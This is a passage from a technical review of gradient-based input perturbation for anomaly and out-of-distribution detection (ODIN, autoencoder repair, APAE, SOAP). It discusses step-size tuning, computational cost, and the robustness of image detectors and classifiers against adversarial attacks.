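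This limits the claim that supervised detectors gain more, but does not refute it. SLA2P uses no human labels, but its network still learns to separate classes, and its score is computed from that network's probabilities. Learning to separate classes may be what makes the gradients useful, regardless of where the labels come from. Wang and colleagues did not test this, which would require applying the perturbation to a second detector that uses the same features but has no classification task.

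SLA2P does not report results for ODIN's direction either. If its gain were a first-order effect, a small step towards higher confidence would lower AUROC, and the gain would be evidence against using ODIN's direction on such classifiers. But SLA2P's step is 1,000 times the gradient, which may be too large for the first-order formula to hold.

### Moving an image onto the normal data

An autoencoder trained on sound parts may rebuild a whole photograph badly when only a small area is faulty, and it often blurs fine detail even in sound areas. Both errors make sound pixels look anomalous. Dehaene, Frigo and colleagues (2020), in *Iterative energy-based projection on a normal data manifold for anomaly localization*, therefore use the autoencoder's gradient to repair the photograph itself. Starting from the original x₀, they take repeated steps

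xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − α · ∇E(xₜ), with E(xₜ) = L(xₜ) + λ‖xₜ − x₀‖₁

L is the reconstruction error of the current image. The other term penalises the total change to the pixels, which favours repairs that leave most of them unchanged. In the experiments, α was 0.5 and λ was 0.05, and the descent stopped once L fell below its lowest value in the training set. Dehaene and colleagues also describe an optional way to speed up the descent, which multiplies the gradient at each pixel by that pixel's squared reconstruction error, so pixels that the network already rebuilds well hardly change.

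They then compare the repaired photograph with the original, using a measure of how much the local structure differs. This gives every pixel an anomaly score. On MVTec-AD, the collection of factory products, they tested four autoencoders that differed in their training loss or in how they modelled probabilities. The values below are AUROCs for plain reconstruction and for the repaired image:

| Autoencoder | Mean of 15 products | Carpet | Leather | Screw |
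|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on squared error | 0.804 → 0.888 | 0.539 → 0.734 | 0.751 → 0.921 | 0.979 → 0.980 |
| Trained on structural difference | 0.818 → 0.864 | 0.545 → 0.774 | 0.710 → 0.602 | 0.983 → 0.925 |
| Variational | 0.829 → 0.893 | 0.580 → 0.735 | 0.834 → 0.925 | 0.958 → 0.945 |
| Variational, learned variance | 0.825 → 0.888 | 0.648 → 0.727 | 0.818 → 0.897 | 0.976 → 0.972 |

A variational autoencoder encodes each image as a probability distribution instead of a single point. AUROC fell in five of the 60 combinations of network and product. Three of those five were on screws, where plain reconstruction was already close to perfect.

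These AUROCs measure the ranking of pixels, so they show that gradient-based changes can help an autoencoder trained only on normal data locate faults, but not that the changes improve its ranking of whole images. The repair could make the outline of a scratch much clearer without improving the decision about which parts to reject.

### Why many steps are unlike one

ODIN uses the score of the altered image. After a full repair, this score would be nearly useless, because the descent stops at the same level of reconstruction error for every image. The images would still differ in how far they had to move to reach that level. A single sign step, however, moves every pixel with a non-zero gradient by exactly ε, so the distance moved is almost useless for telling images apart, and only the change in score can help.

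*Self-Supervised Training with Autoencoders for Visual Anomaly Detection* (2022) trains an autoencoder on corrupted images so that it approximates f(x), the point of the normal data closest to an input x. The network does this in one pass, with no gradient steps at test time. If the approximation were exact, the anomaly score d(x) = ‖x − f(x)‖ would be the distance to the normal data, and away from those data its gradient would have a Euclidean length of 1 wherever it exists. Moving every input the same distance down this gradient would then lower all scores equally and leave the ranking unchanged, as long as no input reached the normal data.

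A sign step is different because its effect depends on the gradient's L1 norm, which is larger when the gradient is spread over more values. Take two photographs with 3,072 values each, both at a distance of 1.0 from the normal data. One shows a part with a small fault that affects 48 values equally, so its gradient has an L1 norm of √48, or about 7. The other shows a sound part with faint noise spread equally over all 3,072 values, so the norm is √3,072, or about 55. With ε = 0.01, the faulty part's score falls to 0.93 and the sound part's to 0.45. The step would therefore separate local faults from harmless noise. But if sound parts deviate only in small areas, the step would lower their scores less than that of an anomaly that alters the whole image slightly, such as a change of colour.

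Real autoencoders are not exact projections, so measured gradients matter more than this calculation. For their plain variational autoencoder, Dehaene and colleagues used the size of the loss gradient at each pixel as a score. Its AUROC was above 0.5 for all 15 products, from 0.580 for carpet to 0.843 for transistors, so faulty pixels tended to have larger gradients than sound ones. That might look like a reason for ODIN's step to fail. But for a squared reconstruction error with e = x − x̂, the gradient is

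∇ₓs = 2(I − J)ᵀe

where I is the identity matrix and J contains the slopes of the rebuilt image with respect to the input. The gradient grows with the error e itself. As with Deep SVDD's squared distance, a larger gradient at a higher score does not show that a step would reorder anything.

The repaired images gave a higher AUROC than this single gradient for every product, partly because of the measure used to compare images. For photographs of metal grids, the gradient reached 0.635 and the squared reconstruction error 0.823. Replacing squared error with a measure of structural difference raised the AUROC to 0.888 without any repair, and adding the repair raised it to 0.961.

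### Searching for a better code

Goodge, Hooi and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Under Adversarial Impact*, leave the input unchanged and adjust its code, the short list of numbers z from which the decoder D rebuilds it. Their Approximate Projection Autoencoder (APAE) starts from the encoder's z and repeatedly moves it to lower the reconstruction error:

zₜ₊₁ = zₜ − α · ∇_z ‖x − D(zₜ)‖²

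APAE then divides the remaining error in each feature by the typical error for that feature and uses the result as the anomaly score. Goodge and colleagues designed the method to resist deliberate attacks on industrial sensor data, but it also changes the scores of inputs that have not been attacked.

Like ODIN's step, the search helps only if it lowers the scores of normal inputs more than those of anomalies. It may not, because the encoder was trained to produce good codes for normal inputs, which may leave the search little to improve. The encoder's code for an anomaly may be poor, and a better one may exist.

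Lo, Oza and Patel (2021), in *Adversarially Robust One-class Novelty Detection*, tested APAE on images, along with SOAP, a method that alters the input at test time to lower the loss on a task that needs no human labels. In this case the task was recognising how far an image had been turned. They trained a separate autoencoder for each normal class or product. On inputs that nobody had attacked, the mean AUROCs were:

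| Data | Plain autoencoder | APAE | SOAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.964 | 0.925 | 0.940 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.892 | 0.861 | 0.876 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.550 | 0.552 | 0.546 |
| MVTec-AD | 0.667 | 0.621 | 0.540 |
| ShanghaiTech (surveillance video) | 0.523 | 0.510 | 0.432 |

APAE lowered AUROC on four of the five collections and SOAP on all five. On CIFAR-10 and the surveillance video, even the plain autoencoder was close to chance, so the results on the other three collections are more informative. Both methods were also slower than the plain autoencoder, which processed about 18,000 small images per second, compared with 4,000 for APAE and 3,100 for SOAP.

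The search may not account for all of APAE's losses, because rescaling the errors also changes the ranking and Lo and colleagues did not test the two separately. SOAP has a similar problem because its extra task requires changes to the training.

On MVTec-AD, APAE lowered AUROC, while Dehaene and colleagues' repair raised it for most products. These results do not contradict each other, because Lo and colleagues ranked whole photographs, shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, while Dehaene and colleagues ranked individual pixels in 128 by 128 images. Where each method searches may also matter. Dehaene and colleagues changed the input because a search over codes has to recreate all the fine detail through the decoder, whereas a repair keeps the original photograph's detail.

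### Training an encoder to respond to corruption

*PCU* (2026) trains an encoder to move its features further as Gaussian noise gets stronger. An extra output predicts the noise strength from the features, and another loss term keeps the features varied.

The anomaly score combines how far the input's features lie from a running average of clean features, how sensitive they are to perturbation, and how stable they are near the input. On a range of tabular datasets, the paper reports stable scores and detection "competitive" with other methods, particularly for anomalies close to the normal data. It says the method is weak on datasets that mix feature types, because Gaussian noise does not suit every type.

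Deep SVDD's training may flatten the features around normal inputs. The training in *PCU* prevents this but does not constrain the slopes around anomalies. An ODIN-style step towards the clean average might therefore shorten the distances of normal inputs more than those of anomalies, but the paper does not test this.

### Deep SVDD, one-class SVMs and density models

None of the studies described here, except possibly Gloumeau's comparison of training types, reports AUROC for Deep SVDD, a one-class SVM or a density model before and after an ODIN-style step on the detector's own score. Abdelzad and colleagues used a one-class SVM, but they moved the image along a classifier's gradient. The survey of explainable anomaly detection by Wang and colleagues, which shares its first author with *SLA2P*, lists four image methods based on input perturbation: ODIN, the Mahalanobis detector, *Generalized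 ODIN* and SLA2P. All four depend on a network trained to separate classes.

The *SLA2P* paper gives a likely reason for the gap, that anomaly detectors usually have no softmax output to perturb. This makes ODIN hard to copy exactly, but the idea can still be tested on detectors with differentiable scores, such as Deep SVDD, a density model, or a one-class SVM with a smooth kernel. The experiment would need no new training, because the same detector would score the same test inputs at ε = 0 and at several small values of ε, with perturbations in both directions.

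## Reports of no gain or lower performance

A gradient step on the input does not always improve anomaly detection, even when the classifier was trained with labelled classes. On ImageNet, two groups of researchers found that the step either did not improve detection or made it slightly worse. On smaller images, the result depends heavily on the step size ε, and a badly chosen value can make ODIN perform worse than the plain softmax score.

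### Two results on ImageNet

Huang and colleagues ran ODIN as a baseline for their GradNorm score, which does not perturb the image. The classifier was a ResNetv2-101 trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and the anomalies were photographs of plants and animals, scenes from two datasets, and textures. Perturbation did not improve detection further, so they set ε to zero. They give no figures for the perturbed runs, so perturbation may have lowered AUROC or left it unchanged.

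Their ODIN results for ImageNet therefore measure temperature scaling alone. Compared with the plain softmax score, ODIN raised average AUROC from 0.793 to 0.826 and lowered FPR95 from 77.0% to 73.0%. *Out-of-Distribution Detection & Applications With Ablated Learned Temperature Energy* (LeVine, Pikus and colleagues, 2024) copies these figures into its own comparison, where a reader could easily mistake them for results of input perturbation.

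LeVine and colleagues also tested perturbation directly, on a detector they call AbeT. Like *Generalized ODIN*, its network computes a separate temperature T(x) for each image. The logit for class i is a cosine similarity gᵢ(x) divided by that temperature, and the anomaly score is

s(x) = −ln Σᵢ exp(gᵢ(x)/T(x))

Normal images should have strongly negative scores, and anomalies should have scores closer to zero. On ImageNet, with the same four kinds of anomaly, perturbation raised average FPR95 from 40.0% to 41.8% and lowered AUROC from 0.918 to 0.913. The paper reports the rise in FPR95 as 4.58%, which is relative to the starting value; the absolute rise is 1.83 percentage points.

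Another table in the paper gives the unperturbed detector an FPR95 of 43.4% and an AUROC of 0.919. Compared with those values, perturbation would have improved FPR95 but lowered AUROC. The results are clearer for individual anomaly sets. Every step size that LeVine and colleagues tried raised FPR95 on three of the four sets, while small steps lowered it slightly on the fourth, the scene collection Places365.

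One possible reason is that the step did not follow the gradient of AbeT's own score. LeVine and colleagues say it used the sign of the gradient from the prediction, as in ODIN. The top probability depends on the gaps between logits, whereas AbeT's score depends on their overall level. Suppose there are only two classes, and an image's logits are 5 and 4 after division by the temperature. Its top probability is 0.73 and its AbeT score is −5.31. A step that changes the logits to 4 and 2.5 raises the top probability to 0.82, because the gap grows, but it also raises the anomaly score to −4.20. If this happens more often to normal images than to anomalies, AUROC falls.

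Hsu and colleagues, who introduced the learned temperature, found that perturbation helped their cosine score on CIFAR-100. Unlike AbeT's score, theirs leaves out the temperature. The images and networks also differ, so the choice of score may not explain the opposite results.

### How the best step size varies

In *No True State-of-the-Art?*, Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021) compared detectors on 16 pairs of normal and anomalous data. They trained ResNet-34 classifiers on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or SVHN, once with all the training images and once with a tenth of them. They tried 11 step sizes from 0 to 0.2 for both ODIN and a Mahalanobis detector that uses only the features just before the output. For ODIN, they also tried four temperatures from 1 to 1,000.

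These are the step sizes that gave the highest AUROC for some of the pairs. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities' faces, and STL-10 contains photographs of animals and vehicles:

| Normal data | Anomalies | ODIN, all training data | ODIN, a tenth | Mahalanobis, all training data | Mahalanobis, a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0 | 0.0005 | 0 | 0.01 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
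| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0 | 0.01 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| CIFAR-100 | STL-10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.0005 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.01 |

With all the training data, the best ε for ODIN was zero in four of the 16 pairs, so none of the perturbations tested raised AUROC in those four. With a tenth of the data, the best ε increased in 13 pairs and stayed the same in the other three.

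The two detectors used the same networks and images but often worked best with different perturbation sizes. For a CIFAR-10 classifier trained on all the data, ODIN did best without perturbation when the anomalies were house numbers and with an ε of 0.005 when they were faces. The Mahalanobis detector did best with perturbation for the house numbers and without it for the faces. Whether perturbation helps therefore depends not only on the classifier and the anomalies but also on which score researchers compute from the classifier's output or features, as the condition on gradient norms implies.

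Tajwar and colleagues warn that an arbitrary ε above zero can make ODIN worse than the plain softmax score. They illustrate this with CIFAR-100 as normal data and SVHN as anomalies, at a temperature of 1,000. The best ε for the classifier trained on all the data performed poorly on the one trained on a tenth of it, and vice versa. They also say that the best ε depends on the network's architecture, but they cite earlier work for this because their own experiments used only one architecture.

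On the same pair of datasets, Huang and colleagues found that ODIN performed worse than plain softmax. They used a smaller network, ResNet-20, with a temperature of 1,000 and an ε of 0.004. ODIN's AUROC was 0.669, compared with 0.726 for plain softmax, and its FPR95 was 94.8%, compared with 86.3%. In Tajwar and colleagues' experiment, the best settings for this pair, a temperature of 10 and an ε of 0.01, gave an AUROC of 0.962, compared with 0.807 for plain softmax.

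The perturbation probably caused most of the loss on the smaller network. At a temperature of 1,000 and without perturbation, ODIN should rank images much as the energy score does, since both depend mainly on the largest logit. On the other three anomaly sets that Huang and colleagues used for CIFAR-100, the two scores had AUROCs within 0.01 of each other, but on SVHN the energy score reached 0.764, almost 0.1 above ODIN. Running ODIN without perturbation on these images would have settled the question, but Huang and colleagues did not do so.

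### What the step adds when the settings are ideal

Tajwar and colleagues report the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC at ε = 0 and at the best ε. Because this detector has no temperature parameter, the comparison isolates the effect of perturbation. With all the training data, the best ε raised AUROC by 0.014 to 0.062 in 12 of the 16 pairs and was zero in the other four. The average gain over all 16 pairs was 0.022.

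ODIN's gains varied more. The best settings raised AUROC by 0.005 or less in 12 of the 16 pairs, compared with a temperature of 1,000 and no perturbation. The three largest gains all occurred with CIFAR-100 as normal data: 0.150 for SVHN, 0.070 for TinyImageNet and 0.068 for LSUN scenes. The best temperature was 10 in all three cases, so part of the gain may come from the lower temperature.

In four pairs the best temperature was 1, so ODIN differed from plain softmax only in the perturbation. AUROC rose in three of them, for instance from 0.900 to 0.908 for a CIFAR-10 classifier with TinyImageNet as anomalies. But the share of normal images rejected when the detector catches 95% of anomalies rose in all four, from 53.8% to 62.3% in the TinyImageNet case. In these pairs, the perturbation therefore made the detector worse for inspectors who need to catch nearly all anomalies.

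For CelebA, another of the four, even AUROC fell, from 0.743 to 0.725. That should be impossible on a fixed set of networks, because the search included the plain softmax score (a temperature of 1 with no perturbation). Tajwar and colleagues average their results over three runs but list the best settings from only the last, and settings chosen on one run could do worse on the others.

The effect of perturbation also depended on the amount of labelled data. Over the five anomaly sets for CIFAR-10, the best step raised the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC by an average of 0.015 when the classifier was trained on all the training images and by 0.045 when it was trained on a tenth of them. The classifier trained on less data had a test accuracy of 82.2% rather than 95.8%, and its detector had more errors left to correct. Still, these results do not fit a simple rule that more label information makes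 perturbation more useful.

### Tuning on the anomalies used in the test

Liang and colleagues tuned ODIN on examples of the test anomalies. One objection is that this makes the method look better than it would be in practice. Tajwar and colleagues went further in their tuned results by trying every setting on the test images and recording the best.

Picking the best of many settings can inflate a result by chance, but only slightly with test sets this large. With 10,000 normal and 10,000 anomalous images, the sampling error of an AUROC near 0.9 is about 0.002. The larger problem is that each anomaly set receives its own ε, whereas a factory has to fix one value in advance and use it for scratches, missing screws and every other defect. For a CIFAR-10 classifier trained on a tenth of the data, the best value for ODIN was 0.0005 when the anomalies came from CIFAR-100 and 0.05 when they came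 from SVHN, so any single value would be far from ideal for at least one of them.

Hsu and colleagues reply that normal images alone are enough to choose ε. When they chose it this way, perturbation raised AUROC in most of their own comparisons, so tuning on anomalies cannot explain all the gains in the literature. But their search did not include zero, which was the best choice in a quarter of Tajwar and colleagues' pairs. LeVine and colleagues based their search for AbeT's step size on Hsu and colleagues' method, and the step size they selected made detection worse.

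Tajwar and colleagues, like Hsu and colleagues, assume that no anomalies are available, but they say there is "no principled way" to set ε under that assumption, so they set it to zero. Their main comparison therefore tests ODIN without its perturbation, and this version had a higher AUROC than plain softmax in 14 of the 16 pairs.

Another option is to tune ε on stand-in anomalies. For the Mahalanobis detector, Huang and colleagues used images that they had altered with the fast gradient sign method to fool the classifier. This requires no real anomalies, but an ε chosen for altered images may not suit photographs of unfamiliar objects. On ImageNet, the detector's average AUROC was 0.620, well below that of plain softmax. The perturbation may not be the cause, since Huang and colleagues suspect that the detector's model of each class breaks down when there are 1,000 classes.

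### Catching the classifier's own mistakes

Out-of-distribution tests count a normal image as normal even if the classifier mislabels it. In practice, it would often be better to reject such an image too. Corbière (2022), in *Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving*, proposes a score called KLoS for detecting anomalies and misclassified inputs together, and examines how perturbations in ODIN's direction affect this score.

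A step that improves anomaly detection can make the classifier's mistakes harder to detect. Suppose that, on the factory line, a sound part that the classifier labels correctly scores 1.0, a sound part that it mislabels scores 1.9, and a faulty part scores 1.8. If the gradient norm is 30 for the mislabelled part and 5 for the other two, a step of 0.04 lowers the scores to 0.8, 0.7 and 1.6 respectively, so the faulty part now ranks above the mislabelled one, which has fallen below the correctly labelled part.

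The faulty part now scores higher than both sound parts, so AUROC for faults rises from 0.5 to 1.0. But the misclassified part now scores lower than the correctly labelled one, so AUROC for mistakes falls from 1.0 to 0. Such gradients are plausible at a temperature of 1, where less confident predictions tend to have larger gradients and misclassified inputs tend to have less confident predictions.

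LeVine and colleagues measured how much misclassified images affect ordinary anomaly detection. With CIFAR-10 as normal data, they tested four detectors on separating anomalies from correctly classified images and, separately, from misclassified ones. The FPR95 of *Generalized ODIN* was 15.6% with correctly classified images and 42.7% with misclassified ones. All four detectors had more trouble with misclassified images, so a step that lowers the scores of those images has the most room to improve AUROC, by making the classifier's mistakes look more normal.

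### A step that ruins one score and improves another

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Dermatology Using Input Perturbation and Subset Scanning*, Kim, Tadesse and colleagues (2021) deliberately chose a perturbation that makes the softmax score useless. They trained a DenseNet-121 classifier to recognise skin diseases in images taken with a dermatoscope, a magnifier for examining skin. The anomalies were images of skin disease taken mostly with ordinary cameras and phones.

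Their detector looks inside the network for groups of units that respond unusually strongly. It treats each layer as follows:

1. It records how strongly each unit responds to a set of normal images.
2. For a test image, it gives each unit a p-value, which is roughly the share of normal images that produce an equal or stronger response. If one of 99 normal images does so, the p-value is (1 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 0.02.
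3. It searches for the group of units whose p-values are, taken together, the most surprising. The degree of surprise is the layer's anomaly score.

A layer with 1,000 units has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible groups. Because of a mathematical property of the measure of surprise, it is enough to check the group of k units with the lowest p-values for each k from 1 to 1,000, which leaves only 1,000 groups.

Kim and colleagues combined this search, called subset scanning, with a temperature of 2 and an ε of 0.2, which is 50 times the largest step that Liang and colleagues tried. They applied the perturbation to the normal images as well as the test images. The AUROC values were:

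| Score | Perturbation | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | None | 0.744 |
| Softmax | ε = 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Subset scanning, first layer | None | 0.416 |
| Subset scanning, first layer | ε = 0.2 | 0.854 |
| Subset scanning, sum of all layers | ε = 0.2 | 0.910 |

The same altered images gave chance-level results at the output and good results in the first layer. A step of this size could, for example, push the classifier's confidence close to its maximum for both groups, which would remove the differences between their softmax scores. The first layer responds to edges and colours, which differ between the two kinds of camera whatever the classifier predicts.

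In the first-layer comparison, the perturbation made a large difference, though somewhat less than the table suggests. The unperturbed score's AUROC of 0.416 means that it ranked most pairs of normal and anomalous inputs in the wrong order, and reversing it would have given 0.584. Kim and colleagues do not report the sum of all layers without perturbation, so the AUROC of 0.910 with perturbation does not show how much the step contributed. They also do not compare the step with random noise of the same size, which would show whether the direction of the gradient matters. They chose the settings by checking the softmax score's AUROC on the anomalies, so this method, too, needs examples of anomalies.

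Kim and colleagues tuned ODIN for each of two kinds of anomaly on the other kind. To detect the camera pictures, they tuned it on images of two diseases left out of training. This gave an ε of zero, meaning no perturbation, and an AUROC of 0.745, almost the same as plain softmax. They did not report how ODIN's usual small step affects the camera pictures. To detect unknown diseases, their own method scans the images without perturbing them.

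### The cost of perturbing every image

ODIN adds a backward pass and a second forward pass, which roughly triples the computation for each image. The backward pass to the pixels multiplies by the same weights as a forward pass, in the opposite direction, so it needs about as much arithmetic. ODIN also needs more memory, because the backward pass uses intermediate results that a forward pass alone can discard. GradNorm avoids most of this overhead because it needs gradients only for the last layer.

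Tuning requires extra computation once. For each image, Tajwar and colleagues' search for ODIN's settings uses one forward pass on the original, a backward pass for each of the four temperatures, and a forward pass for each of the 40 altered images. That makes 45 passes, compared with one for the softmax score.

LeVine and colleagues consider it an advantage that AbeT needs no backward pass. In one of their tests, the forward pass took 0.94 seconds with the learned temperature and 0.93 seconds without it, but they did not time input perturbation.

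Many more recent detectors, including many that beat ODIN in the 2026 tests of i-ODIN, also leave the image unchanged. In *Prior Distribution and Model Confidence*, Kazanskii and Kasianov (2025) trust a prediction only if enough training images lie close to the test image in a feature space. This needs no gradients, but it requires storing features for the whole ImageNet training set and searching them for every test image. They write that ODIN often needs separate calibration for each dataset, and that their analysis is not a direct benchmark against detectors like it.

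## Tests against deliberate attacks

If a dishonest supplier alters photographs of faulty parts, the alteration goes in the same direction as ODIN's step, so the step may reinforce it instead of undoing it.

### The step follows the evader

Corbière describes ODIN's step as an inverse adversarial perturbation. That description fits attacks on classifiers, but attackers can push an anomaly detector's scores in either direction. ODIN's step lowers anomaly scores, so it partly undoes an attack that raises the scores of sound parts to get them rejected, but it adds to the effect of an attack that lowers the scores of faulty parts to get them accepted.

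Suppose an evader changes each pixel of a faulty part's photograph by at most γ, in the direction that lowers the score. To first order, the gap between this faulty part a and an unaltered sound part n after the detector's own step is

s(a) − s(n) − γ · G(a) + ε · (G(n) − G(a))

The last term is the same as without an attack, so the step does nothing specific against the alteration.

If all gradient norms in the factory example are 30, an evader with γ = 0.04 lowers the faulty parts' scores from 1.8 and 2.9 to 0.6 and 1.7. The sound parts stay at 1.0 and 2.0, so AUROC falls from 0.75 to 0.25. A detector step of 0.04 then lowers all four scores by 1.2, so AUROC stays at 0.25. If the norms are 30 for sound parts and 5 for faulty ones, the same attack lowers the faulty scores only to 1.6 and 2.7, which leaves AUROC at 0.75. The detector's step then raises it to 1.0.

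The favourable case assumes that the faulty parts' gradients stay small after the alteration. But an adaptive attacker would look for an alteration that gives a low score after the detector perturbs the input.

Reversing the step, as PRO does, would undo some of the evader's change but add to the saboteur's. The right direction for each photograph depends on who altered it, if anyone did, and the detector does not have that information.

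### One-class detectors

Lo and colleagues attacked autoencoders trained on normal images alone. Their attacker knows the network and alters every test image, raising the reconstruction error of normal images and lowering that of anomalies. The largest change to a pixel ranged from 2/255 of the brightness scale for factory products to 25/255 for handwritten digits. These are the mean AUROCs under their main attack:

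| Data | Plain, not attacked | Plain, attacked | Adversarial training | SOAP | APAE | PrincipaLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.964 | 0.051 | 0.357 | 0.504 | 0.104 | 0.706 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.892 | 0.088 | 0.368 | 0.475 | 0.174 | 0.613 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.550 | 0.034 | 0.145 | 0.131 | 0.097 | 0.246 |
| MVTec-AD | 0.667 | 0.032 | 0.053 | 0.092 | 0.058 | 0.243 |
| ShanghaiTech | 0.523 | 0.034 | 0.168 | 0.002 | 0.048 | 0.223 |

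Under attack, the plain autoencoder performs far below chance. Reversing its score would not help, because an attacker who knew about the reversal would push the scores the other way.

Adversarial training here uses only normal images, altered to raise their reconstruction error. APAE, which searches for a better code at test time, gave less protection than adversarial training on four of the five datasets. SOAP, which alters the input to lower the loss on a separate task, did better than adversarial training on three datasets and worse on two.

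PrincipaLS, Lo and colleagues' own defence, restricts the decoder's input. The encoder turns a 32 by 32 image into a 4 by 4 grid, with a list of features at each of the 16 positions. PrincipaLS replaces each list with one number, the strength of a single feature pattern learned from normal images. It then approximates the 16 numbers with a combination of eight learned maps. The feature pattern and the maps are fixed after training, so an attacker can influence only the eight weights. The decoder tends to produce output that resembles normal data from any input, which leaves a large reconstruction error for anomalies.

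Some of the defence's gain comes from adversarial training, which it also includes. On MNIST, adversarial training alone gave an AUROC of 0.357, reducing each feature list to one number raised this to 0.566, and adding the learned maps raised it to 0.706. Across seven autoencoder-based detectors on MNIST, PrincipaLS gave AUROCs between 0.599 and 0.741 under attack, compared with 0.051 to 0.295 without a defence. But on CIFAR-10, MVTec-AD and the surveillance video, the protected autoencoder still ranked inputs worse than chance.

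An attacker who can alter both sound and faulty parts is stronger than the dishonest supplier, who alters only faulty ones. Lo and colleagues also tested attacks on a single group:

| Data and detector | Only normal images altered | Only anomalies altered | Both altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, plain | 0.167 | 0.939 | 0.051 |
| MNIST, PrincipaLS | 0.905 | 0.881 | 0.706 |
| Fashion-MNIST, plain | 0.284 | 0.788 | 0.088 |
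| Fashion-MNIST, PrincipaLS | 0.786 | 0.781 | 0.613 |
| CIFAR-10, plain | 0.111 | 0.332 | 0.034 |
| CIFAR-10, PrincipaLS | 0.399 | 0.407 | 0.246 |

Most of the damage to the plain autoencoder on MNIST came from the altered normal images. When only the anomalies were altered, AUROC fell from 0.964 to 0.939, and PrincipaLS made the detector less resistant. Lo and colleagues attribute this to adversarial training on normal images alone, which prepares the network better for altered normal images than for altered anomalies. A factory worried about altered anomalies could therefore choose the wrong defence if it looked only at the results for attacks that alter both.

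Lo and colleagues also designed two attacks against PrincipaLS. One was meant to make its feature restriction ineffective, and the other to push the restricted features away from their original values. Neither lowered AUROC more than the main attack did, which already used gradients computed through PrincipaLS. This is better evidence than most defences have, although two failed attempts do not rule out a stronger attack. Lo and colleagues describe no equivalent attacks designed for SOAP or APAE.

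### ODIN

In *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2020) tested ODIN with DenseNet classifiers against an attack that changed each pixel by at most 1/255, or about 0.0039 on a scale from 0 to 1. That limit is close to the largest step Liang and colleagues considered for ODIN itself. The attack lowered the classifier's confidence on normal images and raised it on anomalies.

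The table gives average AUROCs over six anomaly sets, before and after the attack:

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax | 0.916 → 0.103 | 0.719 → 0.024 |
| ODIN | 0.939 → 0.285 | 0.836 → 0.210 |
| Outlier exposure | 0.985 → 0.251 | 0.877 → 0.029 |
| Outlier exposure with ODIN | 0.986 → 0.343 | 0.901 → 0.200 |
| Adversarial training | 0.872 → 0.667 | 0.718 → 0.413 |
| ALOE | 0.983 → 0.913 | 0.837 → 0.612 |
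| ALOE with ODIN | 0.986 → 0.927 | 0.858 → 0.666 |

ALOE, the paper's own training method, alters normal images to raise the classification loss and alters outliers to make the classifier confident about them. The classifier then learns to label the altered normal images correctly and to give equal class probabilities on the altered outliers. On CIFAR-10, altering the outliers raised AUROC under attack to 0.913, from 0.784 with adversarial training on normal images and unaltered outliers.

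Labels alone do not make a detector robust. Outlier exposure uses both class labels and examples of anomalies, yet its AUROC under attack was far below 0.5 on both datasets. ODIN's AUROC fell less on German traffic signs, from 0.988 to 0.754, but its FPR95 rose from 1.4% to 75.9%.

ODIN had a higher AUROC under attack than plain softmax on both CIFAR datasets, and adding it to ALOE gave a further gain. These figures may overstate ODIN's resistance, because the attack targets the classifier's ordinary class probabilities and ignores ODIN's gradient step. An attacker who took the step into account might lower AUROC further. The gradient step may offer some protection, but ODIN also changes the temperature, and the paper does not report the two changes separately.

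Attacking both normal images and anomalies makes the comparison harder to interpret. ODIN's step partly restores the confidence that the attack removed from normal images, but it also pushes the altered anomalies further towards normal. The step could therefore improve detection overall even if it makes it easier for anomalies to evade the detector. Attacking only the anomalies would show whether it makes evasion easier.

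*Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* reports severe failures even in detectors built on large vision transformers, which were among the strongest available when the paper appeared in 2022. In one example, a small change to a CIFAR-100 image, which the detector should treat as normal, raised its anomaly score from about 1,000 to about 2,800, well inside the range of scores for anomalies from CIFAR-10.

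None of the studies described here tests an ODIN-style step on an anomaly detector against an attacker who accounts for the step. The closest tests with such an attacker are on ordinary image classifiers.

### Classifiers that change their inputs at test time

In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) re-tested nine defences that run an optimisation or another iterative procedure on each test image. Seven change the image before classifying it, and the other two adapt the network or its internal activations. They measured robust accuracy, the share of images that the classifier still labels correctly after an attack. Attacks could change each pixel of a CIFAR-10 image by up to 8/255.

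The table covers the seven defences that change the image. The last column gives the robust accuracy of the same classifier with the test-time defence removed:

| Defence | Aim of the change to the image | Reported (%) | Re-tested (%) | Defence removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu et al. | Move class probabilities away from equality | 65.7 | 61.0 | 63.0 |
| Alfarra et al. | Raise confidence in the predicted class | 79.2 | 66.6 | 66.6 |
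| Shi et al. (SOAP) | Make predictions agree across altered copies | 51.0 | 3.7 | 0.0 |
| Qian et al. | Look unaltered to a second network | 65.1 | 12.6 | 7.7 |
| Hwang et al. | Look unaltered to a second network | 52.7 | 43.8 | 49.3 |
| Mao et al. | Restore structure typical of natural images | 63.8 | 58.4 | 59.4 |
| Yoon et al. | Remove noise with a generative model | 69.7 | 33.7 | 0.0 |

All seven defences did worse than their authors had reported. Three made the classifier less robust, and one made no difference. The defence by Yoon and colleagues made the classifier substantially more robust, but still far less robust than adversarially trained classifiers. The defences also made classification 4 to 518 times slower.

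Alfarra and colleagues' defence is the closest to ODIN because it uses gradient steps to raise the classifier's confidence in its own prediction. Croce and colleagues point out that this should not change the top-ranked class, so it cannot correct a wrong label. It can still interfere with an attack that relies on confidence, because the classifier becomes confident almost everywhere and the gradients become uninformative. An attack that used only the predicted labels reduced robust accuracy to 66.6% with or without the defence. Images altered to fool the undefended classifier reduced it to 63.7% in both cases.

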